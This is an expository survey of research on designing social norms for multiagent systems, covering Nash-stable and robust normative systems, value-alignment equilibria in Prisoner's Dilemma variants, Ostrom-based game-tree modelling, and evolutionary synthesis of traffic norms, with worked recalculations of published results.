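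A designer therefore has to state an objective as well as test for stability. Ågotnes formulates this as a separate problem, which is to decide whether any Nash implementation achieves a given objective. For the shared resource, a natural objective is that both agents get it again and again. Only the even-handed norm guarantees this, and it is not stable, so no Nash implementation achieves the objective, at least as long as the norms carry no penalties.

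### Why finding a good norm is hard

Checking whether one normative system is stable is quick. An algorithm computes each agent's utility twice, once with everyone complying and once with that agent defecting, and the work grows moderately with the size of the graph and the length of the goal lists. Finding a stable system is harder because there are so many candidates. A graph with 40 arrows has about a trillion possible sets of forbidden arrows, before the designer discards those that would leave the system stuck.

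Computer scientists call a problem NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a method that solves every case of them quickly. For co-NP problems, it is the evidence for the answer "no" that is quick to check. Ågotnes and colleagues prove three results:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does an individually rational normative system exist? | NP-complete, even with one agent |
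| Is this normative system Pareto efficient? | co-NP-complete, even with one agent |
| Does a Nash implementation exist? | NP-complete, even with two agents |

The proof for individual rationality turns the satisfiability problem into a question about norms. That problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. For the formula "x or y, but not both", the proof sets up a graph with one agent and a starting state, from which arrows lead to four states labelled "x true", "x false", "y true" and "y false". Besides the trivial goal, the agent has one goal with two conditions. For each variable, the agent must still be able to reach exactly one of the two states, and the formula must be true when each variable takes the value whose state the agent can still reach.

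Initially, all four arrows are legal, so the agent can reach both "x true" and "x false", and the goal fails. A norm makes the agent better off only if it removes one arrow from each pair and the remaining arrows give a solution to the puzzle. Forbidding the moves to "x false" and "y true" works, since it leaves x true and y false. An individually rational norm therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding such norms would also solve every satisfiability problem fast, and computer scientists have searched for decades without finding one.

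The result on Pareto efficiency follows from this one. The empty system, which has no norms, is efficient if no other normative system would make every agent better off. Any system that did would by definition be individually rational, so deciding whether the empty system is efficient is as hard as deciding whether an individually rational system exists. So although a designer can easily verify that a given norm is stable, it is hard to verify that no other norm would serve everybody better.

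These are worst-case results, and particular systems may be much easier. They also measure difficulty relative to the size of the graph, which makes the problem look easier than it is. Ten robots on a grid of 100 cells can occupy 10^20 combinations of positions, so the graph is too large to write down. Ågotnes and colleagues leave more compact descriptions for later work.

Taking the agents' incentives into account does not put the search for a social law in a harder complexity class. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful social law is NP-complete when everybody obeys, and Ågotnes reports the same complexity for finding a Nash implementation that achieves a designer's objective. The search also remains NP-complete in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, where Galimullin and Kuijer let a law permit or forbid an action depending on what groups of agents can bring about.

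### When some agents defect anyway

Some agents will violate even a stable norm. They may never learn of it because a message fails to arrive, or they may be faulty or malicious. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, therefore set incentives aside and ask how much defection a normative system can withstand before it misses its objective. They argue that both of the usual remedies have limits, because designers cannot always make compliance the rational choice, and in large networks violations may be hard to detect and penalties hard to impose across borders.

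In the example, four agents share a computer room at a conference, with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The agents take turns. Under the norm, once an agent holds everything it needs, it must give it all back at its next turn. The objective is for every agent to repeatedly hold everything it needs.

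If a ignores the norm, it can keep the printer forever, and b never gets to use it. If b ignores the norm, a goes without. Compliance by a and b is therefore necessary, but it is not enough. If c and d both ignore the norm, they can keep the two scanners, and b again goes without. If only one of them ignores it, a scanner remains available and the objective holds. Ågotnes and colleagues call a group sufficient if its compliance secures the objective whatever the other agents do. Here a, b and c together are sufficient, and so are a, b and d.

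The resilience of a normative system is the largest number of agents that can defect, whoever they are, without the objective failing. In the computer room it is 0, because a single defection by a or b is enough to make the objective fail. If a leaves the conference, the printer is no longer scarce and the resilience rises to 1. If all four agents need only a PC, it is 2, because two hoarders still leave one PC to share. It would still be 2 with 100 such agents and three PCs, because three hoarders would leave none to share.

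Some objectives do not fit such counts. A plant might avoid overheating as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Ågotnes and colleagues add a logic in which a designer can write conditions like this and ask whether they describe exactly the groups whose compliance is enough.

Testing robustness is hard because extra compliance can do damage. If the objective is to keep something possible, compliance by more agents removes more moves and may remove that possibility too. To be sure that a group is sufficient, the designer must in principle also consider every larger group that contains it, and the problem is co-NP-complete. For objectives about every possible future, extra compliance does no harm, so checking the group itself is enough. Designing a norm that works when only a given group of agents is reliable is harder than testing one.

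Robustness does not depend on why an agent defects, but the reasons matter to a designer. Agent a is necessary because it can take the only printer, which also gives it a reason to defect if it wants the printer for itself. A designer who expected one random defector in four would be too optimistic, since the agents that can do the most damage may also have the most to gain. The designer needs both analyses, the game to identify which agents are likely to defect and the robustness test to check whether the objective still holds if they do.

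An objective written as a logical formula either holds or fails, while the alignment score falls by degrees. A designer could still apply the idea of resilience to the tax example by choosing a threshold for the equality score, such as 0.9, and finding the largest number of evaders that keeps the score above it. It would matter who the evaders were, as in the computer room, because forty in the richest group would withhold far more tax than forty in the poorest.

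### One decision for all rules and all time

In a normative system game, each agent decides once whether to follow every rule that applies to it or ignore them all. Ågotnes describes the choice as a commitment, made before the system starts, to comply always or not at all. Each agent has only two strategies, which keeps the game small, but few real agents face such a choice. A passenger decides whether to buy a ticket for each journey, and may buy tickets while ignoring the ban on eating on the train.

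Bundling rules can make a normative system look more stable than it is. Suppose complying with one rule raises an agent's payoff by 3, complying with another lowers it by 1, and the two effects add up. If the agent must follow both rules or neither, it follows both and gains 2. If it can choose rule by rule, it follows the first, breaks the second and gains 3. A system that is stable when agents must follow all the rules or none may therefore be unstable when they can choose rule by rule, whereas one that is already unstable will remain so, because agents can still break every rule.

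Committing for all time prevents an agent from making its compliance conditional, for example by cooperating only as long as the other does. In many repeated situations, the threat of retaliation keeps both agents compliant, so a model without such threats would be too pessimistic. But threats would not help the two agents that share a resource, because whoever holds it first can keep it for ever, leaving the other with nothing to withhold. Early commitment helps the even-handed norm here, because the agents choose before they know who will start with the resource. Even then, each prefers to defect if the other complies.

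Ågotnes and colleagues note the same limitation in their logic of compliance, where an agent that starts to comply can never stop. They suggest adding a way to release agents from compliance, so that a designer could study a group that complies for three steps and then leaves the task to another group.

*Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems* (Knobbout and Dastani, 2012) models compliance move by move. All agents move at the same time, and a norm can address a group as well as a single agent. The paper defines seven attitudes that a group can have to norms, ranging from never breaking a norm addressed to it or to any of its members, through indifference, to breaking every such norm it can. A designer can then ask what one group can achieve if the others have a given attitude.

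In their example, two trains are at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for one. Each driver can wait or go, and if both go, they crash. One norm forbids both to enter at once. Another, meant to prevent a standstill, forbids the second driver to wait while the first has yet to pass. The first driver can ensure that both pass safely by waiting and then going if the second obeys this norm, or by going at once if the second always breaks it. The second driver cannot ensure safe passage for both, because if it obeys and goes, the first may go too. It can be sure of avoiding a crash only by breaking the norm and waiting.

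Knobbout and Dastani show that an agent may not always be able to comply, contrary to the assumption so far. In their model, the authority sees which state the system moves to, and it counts a violation if the forbidden action could have caused that move. But another agent's choice can cause the same move. A delivery robot that stops because another robot blocks the aisle looks just like one that stops to save its battery, so the authority would record a violation in both cases. An agent in this position cannot avoid violations by its own choices, so a penalty cannot give it a reason to comply.

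When agents decide at every step, they can also comply only some of the time. Over the ten steps of the tax model, an agent has 2^10 = 1,024 fixed sequences of paying and evading, and many more plans if its choices depend on its wealth and group. For example, an agent near the boundary between two groups might pay in one step and evade in the next. A game with only the strategies "always pay" and "always evade" cannot represent this behavior.

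## Scoring norms by the outcome agents settle on

A norm that passes the Nash test can still leave a society poor or unequal, so a designer who wants to promote a value also needs to score the outcome that agents settle on. Two scoring methods come from the same research group as the tax model. The first assumes that the agents care about the value and looks for an equilibrium among them. The second makes no assumption about the agents' motives. It solves the game that the rules create, then scores the result.

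### Agents that maximise a value

*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) adapts the Nash equilibrium to agents that hold values. Each agent i has its own alignment score, Algn_i, for the value it cares about, and agents may care about different values. In this early version, the score is an average over every step of the society's path, whereas the tax model's score depends only on the last state. An agent's strategy, e_i, is its plan for the whole game. The norms come from outside, and the agents cannot change them.

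A combination of strategies (e_1*, …, e_n*) is an alignment equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other strategy e_i that it could use,

Algn_i(e_1*, …, e_i*, …, e_n*) ≥ Algn_i(e_1*, …, e_i, …, e_n*)

In this kind of equilibrium, no agent can raise its own alignment score by changing only its own strategy. The agents maximise a value, which need not be their payoff. An agent that cares about equality may give up money to stay level with the others. The ordinary Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the game lasts one round and each agent's preference is its payoff.

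Montes and Sierra also define Pareto optimal alignment. A combination of strategies has this property if no other combination raises one agent's alignment score without lowering another's. An alignment equilibrium may lack this property, just as a Nash equilibrium may not be Pareto optimal.

They leave open the conditions under which an alignment equilibrium exists. If all paths have the same length, however, the score is an expected value and behaves like any other payoff. Nash's existence theorem then guarantees an equilibrium if each agent chooses from a finite list of strategies and may pick one at random. Without randomisation, there may be no equilibrium.

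### Equality and gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Montes and Sierra try out the idea on a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents. Each earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 9 and the other earns 0. The agents start with nothing and keep what they earn.

For equality, the preference after each round depends on the two agents' wealth so far, w_1 and w_2:

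equality = 1 − 2 × |w_1 − w_2| / (w_1 + w_2)

If one agent defects alone in the first round, the agents' wealth is 9 and 0 and the grade is −1. If both then cooperate, they have 15 and 6, and the grade rises to 0.14.

For personal gain, the preference depends only on what the agent earned in the latest round. It is −1 for a payoff of 0, −1/3 for 3, 1/3 for 6 and 1 for 9. This equals the payoff divided by 4.5, minus 1, so an agent that values gain maximises its average payoff.

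Since there are too many possible strategies to compare, Montes and Sierra restrict the agents to two small families of strategies and estimate the scores from 10,000 simulated games. In the first family, each agent cooperates with a fixed probability in every round. If agent 1 cooperates with probability x and agent 2 with probability y, agent 1 earns 3 − 3x + 6y per round on average. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 3 and raises the other's by 6, so two agents that value gain never cooperate. Each scores −1/3, although both would score 1/3 if they always cooperated.

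If both agents value equality, Montes and Sierra report an equilibrium whenever they cooperate with the same probability. This holds for very long games, where chance differences even out, but an independent calculation shows that it does not hold exactly over ten rounds. If agent 2 cooperates 10% of the time, agent 1 scores about 0.67 by doing the same but about 0.74 by never cooperating, because fewer rounds then have only one cooperator. Always cooperating and always defecting remain equilibria, and both give a perfect equality score, so agents that care only about equality have no preference between 3 each and 6 each.

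When one agent values gain and the other values equality, the first never cooperates and the second copies it. Mutual cooperation would raise the first agent's score from −1/3 to 1/3 and leave the second's at 1, so both would accept it, but neither can bring it about alone.

### When one agent reacts to the other

In the second family, agent 2 still cooperates with a fixed probability, but agent 1 responds to the previous round. Under "tit-for-tat" it copies agent 2's last move. Under "mostly cooperate" it defects only if both have just defected, and under "mostly defect" it cooperates only if both have just cooperated. Agent 1 chooses its first move by coin toss.

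The table compares the equilibria that Montes and Sierra report with those that satisfy their definition in an independent calculation from the payoffs.

| Agent 1 values | Agent 2 values | Reported equilibria | Equilibria under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | **Equality** | 2 always cooperates; 1 plays tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | The same, plus: 2 never cooperates; 1 plays mostly defect |
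| **Gain** | **Gain** | 2 never cooperates; 1 plays tit-for-tat or mostly defect | 2 never cooperates; 1 plays mostly defect |
| **Gain** | **Equality** | 2 never cooperates; 1 plays tit-for-tat or mostly defect | 2 never cooperates; 1 plays mostly defect |
| **Equality** | **Gain** | 2 always cooperates; 1 plays tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | 2 always cooperates; 1 plays tit-for-tat. Also: 2 never cooperates; 1 plays mostly defect |

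Tit-for-tat drops out of the second row because agent 2 earns 3.3 per round against it by never cooperating and 5.7 by always cooperating, so it would switch to cooperating. "Mostly cooperate" drops out of the last row because agent 2 earns 5.7 against it by always cooperating and 6 by never cooperating, so it would stop cooperating.

The bigger difference is that mutual defection is an equilibrium in all four rows. If agent 2 never cooperates, tit-for-tat and mostly defect lead to the same moves, so agent 1 has no reason to switch from mostly defect. If agent 1 mostly defects, agent 2 does best by never cooperating, whether it values gain or equality. So even two agents that both want equality can end up defecting, with an equality score of about 0.65 instead of the 0.74 they would reach by cooperating. A reactive strategy adds a cooperative equilibrium but does not remove mutual defection,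 whereas Montes and Sierra conclude that it shifts the equality equilibrium towards cooperation.

These experiments vary the agents' strategies and values but not the norms. Montes and Sierra leave to later work whether taxes, fines and bans would shift the equilibria. The effect of a fine depends on what the agents value. Suppose both agents start with some savings, each cooperates with a fixed probability, and every defection is fined 4. Before the fine, defecting earns 3 more than cooperating, so agents that value gain now always cooperate. If both agents value equality and both defect, they pay the same fine and stay equal. If one of them started to cooperate, it would earn 0 while the other kept 5. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and the fine makes both agents poorer.

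### From written rules to a game tree

Working out equilibria by hand is slow and must be redone whenever a rule changes. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022) automate the process in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework*. They build on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Ostrom used the term "action situation" for a setting in which people act and jointly bring about outcomes. The Action Situation Language is a notation for describing these settings so that a computer can turn them into games.

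A description lists the agents, the features of the environment and the rules. Four types of rule set out who takes part, which role each participant has, which actions each role allows and what the actions lead to. Each rule has a priority. Rules with priority 0 describe the situation without regulation, and higher-priority rules override them where they conflict. To regiment a norm, the designer adds a rule that removes an action. To sanction a violation, the designer adds a rule under which the action leads to punishment with some probability.

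The program then builds a game tree. Starting from the initial state, it adds a branch for every combination of actions the agents can take, works out the resulting states and repeats this until the game ends. The user assigns each agent a utility at every end point. By default, the program solves the tree by backward induction. It finds a Nash equilibrium of the last round, replaces that round with the payoffs the agents expect from it, and works back to the start. The resulting strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means they are an equilibrium in every part of the game. This excludes threats that an agent would not carry out.

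The strategies determine the probability of each end point. Finally, the user grades the end points and computes the expected grade. If the grade measures a value, the expected grade is the alignment score at equilibrium.

### A cap on defection

In one of Montes and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob play the same Prisoner's Dilemma for three rounds. Without regulation, both defect in every round and end with 9 each. The added rule forbids an agent from defecting if it defected in the previous two rounds.

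In the last round, an agent that is allowed to defect does so. Both agents therefore earn 3 if neither is barred from defecting, and 6 if both are barred. If only one is barred, it earns 0 and the other earns 9.

Now suppose both defected in the first round. The table shows each player's total earnings from the second and third rounds, with Alice's first.

| | Bob defects in round 2 | Bob cooperates in round 2 |
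|---|---|---|
| **Alice defects in round 2** | 3 + 6, 3 + 6 | 9 + 0, 0 + 9 |
| **Alice cooperates in round 2** | 0 + 9, 9 + 0 | 6 + 3, 6 + 3 |

Each agent gets 9 in every cell, so neither cares what it does in round 2, and both end with 12. The same method gives 12 each after any other first round. The game has many subgame perfect equilibria, and the cap raises each agent's final wealth from 9 to 12 in all of them. If both agents always cooperated, each would end with 18.

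The new rule raises total wealth from 18 to 24. Equality is perfect with or without the cap, so a designer who scored only equality would see no improvement.

In another variant, Montes and colleagues remove the cap. If both agents defect, a coin toss decides which one gets 9 and which gets 0. They compare this to two countries that both keep polluting, after which extreme weather damages one and gives the other an economic advantage. Mutual defection is worth 4.5 on average instead of 3, and both agents still always defect.

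After two rounds, the agents have 9 each with probability 1/2; otherwise, one has 18 and the other has nothing. On the equality grade from the 2020 paper, the expected score is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0. Without the coin toss, both would have 6 and the score would be 1. The coin toss therefore raises average wealth but lowers equality, without changing the equilibrium strategies. A payoff table would hide the inequality because it would list only the average payoffs, 4.5 each per round. Montes and colleagues chose game trees because the trees preserve the probabilities of separate outcomes.

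A designer can solve only small games exactly in this way, because the number of possible outcomes grows quickly. Three rounds of this game have 64 end points, and ten rounds have more than a million. In the tax model, 200 agents that can each pay or evade have 2^200 combinations of actions in a single step, which is too many for an exact solution.

### What the agents are assumed to want

The agents in Montes and Sierra's 2020 paper care about the value that the score measures. In the Action Situation Language, the user sets the agents' utilities separately from the outcome's score, so the user can model selfish agents and score the outcome for equality, as in the coin-toss example. Utilities can also represent values other than money. If the user sets each agent's utility to its alignment score, the result is an alignment equilibrium that must also hold in every part of the game.

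Designers can miss a problem if they assume that agents share their value. For example, taxpayers who want equality might pay without a fine, so a designer who assumes that all taxpayers want equality could omit the fine needed to make selfish ones pay.

The motives of enforcers matter too, as a game by the political scientist Robert Axelrod shows. In Montes and colleagues' version, an agent that defects gains 3, and everyone else loses 1. A monitor notices with probability 0.6 and may punish the defector, in which case the defector loses 9 and the monitor loses 2. If the monitor punished every defection it noticed, defecting would be worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−6) = −2.4, and the agent would not defect. But the monitor gains nothing by punishing, so it never does, and the agent defects. Adding a second monitor to punish the first doesn't change the outcome, because the second would also lose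 2 by punishing. The same norm would look successful in a model that applied fines automatically.

The doctoral thesis *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) considers agents that have to agree on norms despite having different values. It combines the game-based scoring with a model of other agents' minds, so that an agent can estimate how well a proposed norm serves both its own values and another agent's. Montes suggests using this in negotiations over norms, where a proposal that serves only the agent making it is unlikely to succeed.

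The more recent *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) also puts compliance itself into the utility. It gives an agent credit for how closely an action follows each of eight rules based on Ostrom's design principles, and subtracts a term for expected sanctions. In the printed formula, however, the probability of a sanction depends on the rule and not on the action, so the term lowers the utility of every action equally and cannot deter violations. To deter them, the probability would have to be higher for actions that break the rule.

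### Does the score depend on the solution concept?

A solution concept, such as the Nash equilibrium, defines what counts as a solution to a game. Montes and colleagues let the user choose the solution concept, and mention correlated equilibrium as an alternative, in which the players can coordinate on a shared signal such as a traffic light. If a norm's score changes with the solution concept, or with the equilibrium that the program happens to find, the score may reflect the analyst's choice as much as the norm.

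Their fishing example, taken from Ostrom, shows that the worry is justified. Alice and Bob each sail to one of two fishing spots, worth 10 and 5. If they meet, each decides whether to stay or move to the other spot, which reduces the mover's payoff by 2. If they then meet again, they fight. The winner gets the spot and the loser loses 6. Alice is stronger and, judging by the published probabilities, wins five fights in eight.

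In *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework (Extended Abstract)*, Montes, Osman and Sierra (2023) give an example of how added rules improve outcomes when two fishers choose between two spots. They report that, without regulation, more than half of all games end in a fight. A rule that whoever reaches a spot first may keep it stops the fights, but both fishers race to the better spot. Under a further rule, one fisher, chosen at random, announces a spot before anyone leaves and has priority there. The announcer picks the better spot and the other fisher goes straight to the second one.

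The solution without regulation is not an equilibrium, though. These are the expected payoffs, Alice's first, when the two meet at the better spot:

| | Bob stays | Bob leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays** | 4, 0 | 10, 3 |
| **Alice leaves** | 3, 10 | −1.1, −3.9 |

Alice gets a higher payoff by staying, whatever Bob does, so Bob should leave. In the published solution, Bob always stays and Alice leaves 18% of the time, although her payoff is 3 for leaving and 4 for staying. The program searches for strategies that minimise the agents' total incentive to deviate, and it may have stopped at a near-equilibrium. The same payoffs reproduce the other published probabilities, so a different reading of the game probably doesn't explain the discrepancy.

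When the game is solved exactly, the predicted share of fights falls from about half to zero, even though Alice would gain only 0.18 points on average by correcting her strategy at the better spot. Alice can count on 10 there. Bob would get 3 by following her and 5 by going to the other spot, so the two split up at once. Their payoffs total 15 both without regulation and under the announcement rule, but only 13 under the racing rule, because the loser of the race has to move.

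The original claim would be closer to the truth if the fishers were equally strong. Staying would no longer be Alice's best choice whatever Bob did, and the unregulated game would have several equilibria. In one, both choose at random at every stage, and about 51% of games end in a fight. In others, they split the spots without fighting. They could also toss a coin for the better spot and abide by the result, which would be a correlated equilibrium with no fights.

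A designer can partly answer the objection. Assuming fixed behaviour has the same problem, since it is also an assumption about what agents do, and usually a less plausible one. A designer can also report the range of scores across equilibria instead of a single number. For equally strong fishers, the share of games with a fight is zero in some unregulated equilibria and about half in another, while the announcement rule prevents fights in every subgame perfect equilibrium. The rule's advantage is that it rules out the bad equilibrium, and this holds whichever equilibrium the program finds. The cap on defection is similarly robust, since it gives both agents 12 in every subgame perfect equilibrium. Finally, a designer can check any proposed solution by calculating what each agent would earn from its best alternative, which would have caught the error in the fishing game.

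These checks become harder as the number of agents grows. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) applies empirical game-theoretic analysis to Ostrom's action situations. The method estimates payoffs by simulating agents, then looks for equilibria among the simulated strategies. This avoids building the full tree, but an equilibrium among a few strategies may not hold when agents can use others. Montes and Sierra's two families of strategies have the same limitation.

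## Norms that persist in a changing population

Few agents can solve a game exactly, but a driver or a trading program can notice who is doing well and copy them. Evolutionary game theory studies populations that change this way, where strategies spread if they earn more than the average and decline if they earn less. (In biology, where the theory began, successful animals leave more offspring rather than being copied.) A norm therefore lasts only if the few agents that deviate from it do worse than those that follow it. In the tax model, agents that copied the richest would often copy evaders, so paying would probably not last.

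The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, he gave the credit to George Price, whose unpublished manuscript had prompted the idea. Write ρ(n, m) for the average payoff of an agent that follows n when it meets an agent that follows m. Strategy n is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative m, either

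ρ(n, n) > ρ(m, n)

or

ρ(n, n) = ρ(m, n) and ρ(n, m) > ρ(m, m)

When almost everyone follows n, almost every encounter is with a follower of n, so the first line usually determines whether n is stable. If deviants do as well as followers in those encounters, stability depends on the deviants' rare encounters with one another. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when everyone uses it, but a Nash equilibrium in which a deviant does as well as a follower may fail the second line.

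The replicator equation describes how the population gets there. F(n) is the share of agents that follow n, f(n) is the average payoff (or fitness) of n against the current population, and θ is the average fitness of everyone. The share in the next round is

F'(n) = F(n) + F(n) × (f(n) − θ)

This is one of several models of adaptation. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) also surveys models in which agents switch to a best response to the current population.

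### Two cars at a junction

Suppose two cars on crossing roads reach a junction at the same moment. The payoffs to the row car, shown below, come from *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017).

| | Other car goes | Other car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | 0 (crash) | 1 |
| **Car stops** | 0.7 | 0.7 |

First suppose each car follows one of two rules, "never give way" or "always give way". Neither is evolutionarily stable. If no car ever gives way, they all crash and earn 0, while a single car that gives way earns 0.7. If all cars always give way, they each earn 0.7, while a single car that doesn't earns 1.

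Let x be the share of cars that never give way. Such a car earns 1 when it meets a car that stops, so its fitness is 1 − x, while a car that always gives way earns 0.7. If half the cars never give way, the two fitnesses are 0.5 and 0.7 and the average is 0.6. The new share is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.45. It falls to 0.41 in the following round and to 0.39 in the one after that. If only 10% never give way, their fitness is 0.9 and their share grows. The two rules earn the same when 1 − x = 0.7, so the population settles at 30% that never give way and 70% that always do. (A figure caption in the 2017 paper puts the mix at half and half, which does not fit these payoffs.)

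The mix is stable, but everyone earns only 0.7 on average, no more than a car can get by always stopping. In 9% of encounters two cars that never give way meet and crash, and in 49% both cars stop. In a similar crossroads game in *Coordination*, Sugden (2005) treats both drivers slowing down as worse for both than only one slowing down, because they still have to settle who goes first. If each car earned 0.5 instead of 0.7 when both stopped, the share that never gives way would rise to 42%, and 17% of encounters would end in a crash.

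Now add two norms that depend on where the other car comes from, "give way to the right" and "give way to the left". In a population that gives way to the right, a car is equally likely to be the one that goes and the one that stops, so it earns 0.85 on average. Cars that deviate earn less:

| Rule a car follows among cars that give way to the right | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **Give way to the right** | 0.85 |
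| **Always give way** | 0.70 |
| **Never give way** | 0.50 |
| **Give way to the left** | 0.35 |

Giving way to the right and giving way to the left are therefore both evolutionarily stable. Either norm can displace the 30/70 mix. Going and stopping both earn 0.7 against the mix, so the first cars to adopt a side-based norm do only as well as the others. But when two of these cars meet, they earn 0.85 on average, while cars still playing the mix earn 0.64 against them. The mix therefore fails the second line of Maynard Smith's condition.

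### A search that starts from crashes

In this example the game and its payoffs were known in advance, but the designer of a traffic system cannot list every situation in which cars might crash. A rule for one situation can also cause trouble in another, as when a car stops to give way and the car behind runs into it. In *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2018) present SENSE, a program that discovers the situations by simulation and lets norms compete in them.

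The simulation starts with cars that have no norms. When two cars crash, SENSE goes back one step and records what each car could see and what it did. A car sees only four cells: one on its left, one on its right and two ahead. If both cars went forward when one saw a car coming from its right and the other saw a car coming from its left, SENSE stores the situation as a game with two roles.

It then creates a norm for each combination of roles that could be forbidden the harmful action, including a norm that forbids nothing. For the junction, these are the four rules in the table above, and SENSE gives each to a quarter of the cars. During the search, different cars can carry different norms for the same game, and each car obeys the norm it carries. A car therefore chooses whether to comply by choosing which norm to carry. If it adopts the norm that forbids nothing, it behaves like a car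 that ignores the rules in that situation.

If a car gives way and the car behind hits it, SENSE stores a second game. This game has one role, because only the car behind could see the danger. It has two norms, one that forbids nothing and one that forbids going forward, which amounts to keeping a safe distance.

SENSE estimates payoffs by averaging the rewards that each role received under each combination of norms. Suppose two cars that give way to the left meet three times. The car that goes is safe every time, but the car that stops gets hit from behind once. If a crash counts as 0 and any other outcome as 1, the role that stops has a payoff of (0 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. That payoff rises as more cars learn to keep their distance, so the norms for the two games can spread together. SENSE clears its records at the start of each round because old rewards reflect norms that the cars may no longer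 carry.

After each round of simulation, SENSE updates the norms' shares with a variant of the replicator equation, which multiplies each share by the norm's fitness divided by the average fitness, f(n)/θ. In one worked example, half the cars have a norm that prohibits nothing and half have a norm of giving way to the left. The norms' fitnesses are 0.25 and 0.53, with an average of 0.39, so the shares move from 50/50 to 32/68. The search stops when a single norm has taken over in every game and the shares have not changed for 100 rounds.

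The printed fitness formula is flawed, or at least departs from the textbook one. It weights each payoff by the share of cars that carry the norm itself, as well as by the share that carry the opponent's norm, so a norm gains fitness by being common. The extra factor cancels out when two norms are equally common, but at other shares it can reverse which one is fitter. For example, if the junction has only two rules and 80% of cars never give way, those cars earn 0.2 on average and the others earn 0.7. The printed formula nevertheless gives the cars that never give way a fitness of 0.32 and the others 0.28, so the share that never give way grows. The experiments' code may not contain this factor. If it does, the results favour whichever norm becomes common early.

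### What the cars settled on

Morales and colleagues tested SENSE on two crossing roads in a seven-by-seven grid with four entrances and four exits. At each step a car can go forward one cell, accelerate by two cells or stop. It earns 1 for going forward safely, 0.7 for stopping, 0.35 for accelerating and 0 for crashing. Each round lasts 200 steps. Over 1,000 runs, the shares settled after 54 rounds on average, presumably not counting the 100 rounds needed to confirm the result. SENSE found 89 games of four types.

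| Situation | Games | Norm that took over |
|---|---|---|
| **Two cars cross, and one has to yield** | 17 | Give way to the right (49%) or to the left (51%) |
| **A car follows another that may have to stop** | 25 | Keep a safe distance (100%) |
| **Two cars meet at a blocked junction** | 7 | Both stop (100%) |
| **A car queues behind a blockage** | 40 | Stop (100%) |

The even split in the first row fits the two-car example, where both sides are equally good and the population only has to agree on one. SENSE treats every arrangement of neighbouring cars as a separate game, so the cars need not favour the same side in all of them. They might yield to the right when the road beyond is empty and to the left when it is occupied.

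A second experiment used drivers who are impatient on the approach to the junction, where they would rather accelerate than stop. Accelerating now earned 0.7 and stopping 0.35. In all 1,000 runs, the following cars settled on the norm without prohibitions. That made stopping at the junction dangerous, so the cars there adopted a norm that forbids one of the two from going or stopping, leaving it only able to accelerate. The car from the left speeds through first in half the cases, and the car from the right in the other half.

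A designer who solved these situations separately would end up with norms that together cause rear-end collisions. Giving way at the junction works when there is no traffic behind, and the following car needs no rule when there is no junction ahead, because the leading car never stops. The tax example showed that a norm can fail because its own subjects respond to it, while here a junction norm fails because of how cars in a different situation behave.

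### Raising the reward for stopping

Whether safe norms take over depends on how bad a crash is compared with a delay. Morales and colleagues fixed the payoff at 0 for a crash and 1 for a clear run, and raised the payoff for stopping from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with accelerating always earning half as much as stopping. A low payoff for stopping represents drivers in such a hurry that a delay is nearly as bad as a crash. They ran 1,000 simulations at each level.

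| Reward for stopping | Rounds to settle | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 278 | 0% |
| **0.1, 0.2, 0.3** | 269, 262, 185 | up to 82% |
| **0.7, 0.8** | about 54 | up to 93% |
| **1** | 237 | 100% |

The payoffs explain the results at both ends of the table. If stopping earns nothing, a car never does worse by going than by stopping, and sometimes does better, so the norm without prohibitions spreads and the cars crash. If stopping earns as much as going, a car never does worse by stopping, so the cars adopt norms that forbid both of them to go and avoid every collision by standing still indefinitely.

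In between, a car that follows another faces a gamble. It earns 1 by going if the car ahead moves, and 0 if the car ahead stops. With a stopping reward of 0.7, keeping a distance pays only if the car ahead stops more than 30% of the time. The cars adopted the distance norm in at most 91% of these situations at the best settings. (The first experiment reports 100% with the same rewards, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

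The results for low stopping rewards are harder to explain. At rewards of 0.1 to 0.3, the cars settled on the safe norm in at most 72% of the other situations. Yet if nobody gives way at a junction, everyone crashes and earns 0, so a single car that stops should earn more, at least 0.1. It may earn less than that because the car behind hits it. The fitness formula may also contribute. With a stopping reward of 0.1 and the four norms equally common, a car that never gives way earns 0.5 at first and one that gives way to a side earns 0.3, so the reckless norm takes an early lead that the extra factor would then preserve.

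### What survival secures

To test whether the norms would last, Morales and colleagues gave 100 cars a normative system from the first experiment and ran the process for another 400 rounds. In each round, SENSE picked ten cars at random and replaced about nine of each car's 89 norms with random alternatives. The researchers repeated the test 100 times, and the cars always returned to the original system. Following the norms is therefore rational in the population that the search reaches, because a car that switches to another norm earns less as long as most of the others don't switch.

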